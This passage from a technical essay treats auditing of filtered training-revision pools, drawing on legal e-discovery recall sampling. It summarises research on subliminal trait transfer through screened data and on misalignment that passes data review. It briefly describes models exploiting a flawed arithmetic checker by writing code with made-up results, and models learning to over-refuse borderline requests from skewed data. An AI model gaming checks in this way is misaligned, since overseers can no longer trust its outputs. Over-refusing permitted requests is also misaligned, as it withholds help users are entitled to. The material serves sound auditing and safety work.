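Lawyers also often calculate recall from the elusion sample while assuming that reviewers correctly labelled every document they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers read a million of them and label 250,000 relevant, and a sample suggests that the four million unread documents contain 80,000 more. Recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But samples of the documents that reviewers read show that only 225,000 of the 250,000 are relevant, and that reviewers wrongly discarded another 300,000 relevant documents. Recall is actually 225,000/605,000,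 or 37%.

The article's author has advised plaintiffs in such disputes, but he also cites real cases. In five comparisons from a 2024 study, recall estimates based on elusion were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than estimates from samples of every group. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample put recall at 100%, while an expert's blind reading of a random sample of all the documents put it at 64%. The elusion sample, drawn from documents the software had discarded, contained no relevant ones, but human reviewers had rejected many relevant documents that the software had shown them. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the study covered 45,004 documents and that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant ones.

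Some courts now require broader samples. In a lawsuit over insulin prices, Express Scripts proposed an elusion sample that left out documents that had gone through quality control, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025). The judge worried that this would make the recall figures unreliable and ordered sampling from the full set.

Revision pipelines can also lose good revisions at several stages, such as a duplicate check, a length rule and a judge model. If three stages each keep 90% of the good revisions that reach them, only 73% survive. The rejected pool therefore has to include what each stage discarded.

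Lawyers' usual sample of 2,399 documents can also mislead. It estimates elusion to within two percentage points, which led to what *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation" on that number, but the margin doesn't apply to recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, say such samples may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

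They also warn that the error has no limit if reviewers can guess a document's earlier label. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires verdicts that are independent of the process under test. Hiding the filter's verdict from reviewers requires including rejected revisions in the sample, and an audit of both pools already includes them.

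### When wrongful rejection matters

If the filter discards good revisions at random, the main effect is that fewer remain, and a model can write more. In the example, a filter that kept every good revision and let through the same share of bad ones would need about 108,000 revisions, instead of 120,000, to fill a pool of 100,000. Wrongful rejection can do more harm where the pipeline keeps the original text in place of a rejected correction, as in *RINI*, because the error then stays in the data.

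Selective rejection is a more serious problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that random exclusions mainly reduce precision, while non-random ones can bias the training data. Suppose the rejected pool in the example divides into the categories below, and the auditor finds 55 good revisions among the 100 read from each category.

| Category | Good revisions accepted | Revisions rejected | Good revisions rejected | Share of good revisions kept | Range from 100 reviews |
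|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79,600 | 8,000 | 4,400 | 95% | 94% to 96% |
| Borderline | 14,700 | 6,000 | 3,300 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| High-risk | 4,700 | 6,000 | 3,300 | 59% | 55% to 64% |
| All | 99,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 90% | – |

In every category, 55% of the rejected revisions are good, yet the filter keeps 95% of the good ordinary revisions and only 59% of the good high-risk ones. The auditor therefore has to combine each sample with the sizes of the accepted and rejected pools. The ranges are calculated as if the number of good accepted revisions were known. Estimating that number from a sample of 200 accepted high-risk revisions would widen the last range only slightly, to 54–64%.

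The developer can restore the balance between topics by generating more high-risk revisions. But if the filter rejects a particular style within a topic, it will reject that style in the new revisions too. For example, a filter trained on the preferences of people who reward evasive replies may discard good answers that engage with the request.

To test for this, the auditor can compare the good revisions in the two samples. Suppose 30 of the 55 good rejected revisions are short, compared with 20% of the good accepted ones. Scaled up to the two pools, these figures imply that the filter kept about 77% of the good short revisions and 94% of the other good ones. Comparing all rejected revisions with all accepted ones would confuse the filter's bias with real differences between good and bad revisions. The auditor should also choose which properties to compare in advance, to avoid finding patterns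 that are due to chance.

Research on legal search offers some evidence that missed items often resemble the ones found. *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020) used software to identify 100 topics in a set of relevant documents, and a search that found about 80% of the documents covered all 100. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) also concludes that missed documents seldom contain new topics, even at moderate recall. But a model usually needs many examples, whereas one document may be enough to reveal a fact in a lawsuit. In the table, every category remains after filtering, but the share of high-risk requests among the good revisions falls from 7.3% to 4.7%.

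### Dividing the reviews between the pools

A developer with a fixed number of reviews can divide them according to what each error costs. To estimate the total cost of the filter's errors as precisely as possible, Neyman's rule makes the number of reviews from each pool proportional to

c × N × √(p(1 − p)),

where c is the cost of one error in that pool, N is the pool's size and p is the share of the pool that the filter misjudged. In the example, N × √(p(1 − p)) happens to be about 9,950 for both pools, so only the costs matter.

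| Cost of a bad acceptance, compared with a wrongful rejection | Accepted revisions to read | Rejected revisions to read |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 300 | 300 |
| 5 times as high | 500 | 100 |
| 10 times as high | 545 | 55 |

If the filter rejects good revisions at random, making up for each one takes little more than generating a replacement, so a small sample of the rejected pool is enough. Moving 100 of 600 reviews from accepted to rejected revisions raises the standard error of the bad-acceptance rate only from 0.41 to 0.44 percentage points.

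Legal reviewers, by contrast, have reason to take their largest sample from what the software excluded. For a budget of 2,400 documents, Grossman and Cormack propose sampling 400 that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. Relevant documents are rare among those the software excluded, and finding none in a sample of 1,600 shows that they make up at most 0.23% of that group. With revisions, the rare errors are usually in the accepted pool, so that pool needs the larger sample.

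Testing for selective rejection takes more reviews, because each category needs its own sample. At 100 rejected revisions per category, three categories would use half of a 600-review budget. A developer could run this test when the filter is new or has changed, then review a smaller sample of rejected revisions while the prompts, the revising model and the filter stay the same.

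## What can a review of individual items not reveal?

An auditor who samples both pools can fill in the whole two-by-two table. But every figure in it comes from people who read one revision at a time and compare it with a written standard, and some faults can't be found that way, however many revisions they read.

Financial auditors distinguish sampling risk from non-sampling risk. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), an Irish auditing standard, defines sampling risk as the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than the same checks on every item would. Non-sampling risk covers every other reason for a wrong conclusion. A fault that reviewers would miss even if they read all 100,000 revisions in the same way falls under non-sampling risk, so a larger sample can't help them find it.

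### Faults outside the standard

Suppose the standard covers harmful content, evasiveness and tone but doesn't mention sources, and 20% of the accepted revisions cite a study that doesn't exist. A correct application of the standard would keep these revisions, so they don't count as bad acceptances. A sample of 300 includes about 60 of them, and the reviewers pass them all. If the reviewers read 3,000 and find no other fault, the upper bound on the rate of bad acceptances falls from 1% to 0.1%, but a fifth of the pool still cites invented studies. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that random labelling errors make a measurement noisier, but systematic ones can mislead even in a large sample.

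Reviewers are most likely to miss a filter's errors when they use the same criteria as the filter, because they then overlook the same problems, even if they can't see the filter's decisions.

An auditor can add an open question, such as whether the reviewer would object for any reason to a model learning from this answer. The auditor should count these objections separately so that the bad-acceptance rate keeps its meaning. With the open question added, more reviews help, but if reviewers notice the fault only one time in ten, the audit needs about ten times as many reviews as it would if they always noticed it.

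### Faults of the collection

A pool can also teach a bad habit even when every revision in it is acceptable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. A single use of the word in a metaphor is no reason to reject an answer, and OpenAI did not find the increase alarming at first.

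The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. This reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The pattern also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and warns that reusing a model's answers as training data can reinforce such a pattern.

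More serious habits can build up in the same way. Suppose the standard allows a borderline revision either to answer carefully or to decline politely, and 60% of the 15,000 borderline revisions in the example pool decline. An auditor could correctly approve every one of them, and the model would still learn to refuse most borderline requests. A sample of 200 borderline revisions would contain about 120 refusals, which gives a 95% interval of 53% to 67% for the refusal rate. The audit can therefore reveal the problem if reviewers record whether each revision declines and the developer has set a target refusal rate.

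A slight lean takes more effort to detect. Suppose 2,000 revisions discuss a disputed policy, and 60% of them slightly favor one side. A random sample of 300 from the whole pool would include only about six of these revisions. An auditor would need to read about 190 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this lean from an even split, and so would have to sample the topic separately.

Repetition is even harder for reviewers to see. Suppose the pool consists of 5,000 stock answers, each of which appears 20 times with small changes. A sample of 300 contains 44,850 pairs, of which only eight or nine, on average, are versions of the same answer. If ten reviewers read 30 answers each, fewer than one of these matching pairs, on average, goes to a single reviewer. A program that measures text similarity can search the whole pool for such copies, though it may miss answers that make the same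 argument in different words.

These checks require someone to think of the property first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) automated that step for Dolci, a public dataset that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that roughly match concepts. For each group of related features, they measured how much more strongly the preferred answers showed those features than the rejected ones did, and tested whether this difference was larger in one part of the dataset than in the rest.

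The results closely predicted how a model's answers changed after training on the data, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker, with an R² of 0.58, partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. But a developer needs these narrower predictions to distinguish proper refusals from over-refusal, because refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others. The method also found examples in Dolci that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety.

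Revision datasets also contain pairs, since each revision has a draft. A developer could compare the two to see what else the rewriting changes. However, training on revisions alone differs from training on preferences, so the predictions may be less accurate.

Faults of this kind can also arise when a developer combines datasets that are each sound on their own. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers assemble training data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never audit the whole. In its experiments, examples that correctly rejected false statements led a model to reject true ones too.

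### Traits that readers cannot see in the text

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything but a list of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, leaving out the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

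The effect can be very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The lists contained only numbers, so reviewers would have found nothing about cats even if they had read every list. Yet one student, trained through a very small adapter (added weights that are trained while the original ones stay fixed), named the cat 87% of the time.

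Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student had to share a base model for the effect to occur. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's weights and learns to imitate its outputs moves in the teacher's direction, whatever those outputs are about. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the need for a shared base model on small language models. The researchers counted a student as affected if its preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student.

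| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but transfer is usually far weaker without one. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for a skill. A teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of this ability to a copy of its base model through filtered answers to ordinary instructions, but a student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

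Revision pipelines often meet the condition, because developers tend to train a model on revisions written by a closely related model. For example, the helpful-only model that wrote the *Constitutional AI* revisions could in principle pass a trait to the model trained on them, even if each revision was acceptable. But most of the experiments on this kind of transfer used traits that researchers had installed on purpose, so they don't show how much ordinary revisions pass on.

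The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student that named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. They concluded that the effect was a by-product of training with adapters and strongest at intermediate adapter sizes. Feng and colleagues corrected this. When they tuned the learning rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning reached only 3% with 25,800 lists but could also transfer the trait with far more data.

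The same pool can thus be harmless under one training method and harmful under another, and an auditor can't learn this by reading the pool. Adding different examples of the same kind also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small dataset did not.

Some traits that seem invisible leave traces in the text. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a judge model removes every answer that hints at the teacher's preference. The preference still gets through the filter, but later work found that people and judge models can often identify it from the remaining text. More careful reading may therefore help in such cases, though it can't with lists of numbers.

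Software can sometimes find hidden traits in a dataset that people reading it can't. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the instruction that makes a dataset most predictable to the model. The teacher's real instruction lowered the average prediction error on the number lists from 0.523 to 0.410. Their program searches for an instruction that lowers the error nearly as much, and it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Most of the existing methods they tried never identified it. The search needs access to the model's weights, and it was less reliable when the researchers had changed the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports another method that identifies and blocks such traits without harming performance on the task.

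The concern extends beyond favourite animals. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned.

### One percent of noise or one percent of a lesson

Suppose two pools of 100,000 revisions each contain 1,000 bad ones, a bad-acceptance rate of 1%. The bad revisions in the first pool are unrelated slips, while those in the second all give a child the adult dose of a medicine. The second pool is probably much more dangerous, because its errors all train a model toward the same mistake.

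Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, isolated this difference by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones his program could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random. They scored 48.8% when the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, so in that case they did not favor the correct solutions.

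The advantage over random errors is modest, and smaller models didn't have it. Half of the solutions in this data were wrong, far more than 1%. One type of consistent rule also lost to the correct answers, and the paper does not establish why.

The contrast between random and systematic mistakes is starker in reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues rewarded models for correct arithmetic but built mistakes into the checker. Random mistakes slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", performance stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", the models learned to write out code with a made-up result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Training could collapse even if the checker passed very few wrong answers at the start, so its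 initial error rate did not predict the outcome. The effect is stronger than in a fixed set of revisions because a model in reinforcement learning can learn to exploit a checker's weakness.

Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that wrong labels did the most damage, while spelling and grammar mistakes occasionally improved results slightly. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) tested 23 models and found that models quickly learned some systematic changes to the form of the answers when 25% of the data was affected. A larger share had to be affected before models learned changes to meaning.

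Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether a reader can predict the harm a dataset will cause. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which kinds of misbehaviour increased. Leading AI models that read 100 examples from a dataset predicted these increases poorly. Given one case in which a misbehaviour increased and one in which it didn't, they ranked the two correctly 48% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

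A second method reached 80%. An AI auditor searched the dataset for patterns, and another step scored how consistently those patterns pushed a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple formula then combined the scores with past results. The strongest push in a dataset had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of misbehaviours that appeared. Reading the data can therefore help to predict harm if the reader considers the combined effect of the examples on the model.

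Reviewers can do something similar by sorting the bad revisions they find by cause, and here more reviews do help. Suppose half of the bad revisions in a pool share one lesson. If a sample contains three bad revisions, the chance that at least two of them share that lesson is only 50%. If it contains ten, which takes about 1,000 reviews when 1% of revisions are bad, the chance is 99%.

### Trial training

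A developer can test more directly what a model learns from a pool by fine-tuning a small model on it and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. This can expose an effect that nobody can see in the text, as the experiments on subliminal learning did.

It is less certain how well a small model's behaviour predicts a large one's. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected misbehaviour more than the choice of model, which is encouraging. But AI forecasters that were shown how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data still predicted stronger models' behaviour less accurately than the method based on patterns in the data.

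A trial that uses little compute can also miss the same effects that readers miss. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, a trial with full fine-tuning would have shown a 3% preference for cats, while one with the smallest adapter would have shown 87%. A small model from another family might not pick up the trait at all. The trial model should therefore share the final model's base and training method, although this takes more compute.

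The test questions are another weak point. Published tests for broad misalignment often use about fifty questions, and some use fewer than ten, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a model trained on wrong career advice misbehaved at very different rates across 44 questions. If a fault shows up on one question in 50, a test with ten random questions misses it 82% of the time. Some faults appear only when prompts resemble the bad training examples, as happened with the model trained on insecure code.

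The measured benefit of filtering also depends on the form of the test. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from a set of ordinary conversations. Models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour but showed no clear improvement in a test with long simulated conversations.

### Training with and without a category

If a trial model behaves badly, the developer can retrain it without one category of revisions. *Chunky Post-Training* reports that models trained without the coconot dataset contradicted users less often. Removing the examples that rejected false statements made models reject true statements less often, and so did adding examples that accepted true statements. The developer may therefore be able to fix a skewed pool by adding examples instead of discarding good data.

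Removing data can change a model regardless of what the data contain. When Chen and colleagues deleted a random half of the conversations, three of the four models scored lower on the multiple-choice test than under any other treatment, including no filtering. A fair comparison therefore needs a control run that leaves out the same number of revisions at random.

The method also finds only faults that match the developer's categories. If two categories produce the same habit in the model, removing only one of them may change little. With 12 categories, removing each one separately takes 12 runs, and removing every pair takes another 66.

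### Tracing behaviour back to data

Developers can also start from an odd behaviour and look for its source. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and traced the use of "goblin" to the Nerdy reward. It then removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. The search also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

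Tracing can only begin once someone has noticed the behaviour, and it may finish too late. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins. Finding a word in training examples also doesn't prove that those examples caused the habit. Retraining the model without them is a stronger test.

Subliminal traits may not come from individual examples that a reviewer could find. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's lists of numbers with random ones that preserved only how often each number occurred. In one family of models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect. Much of the signal was in the overall frequencies, so no single list was responsible for it.
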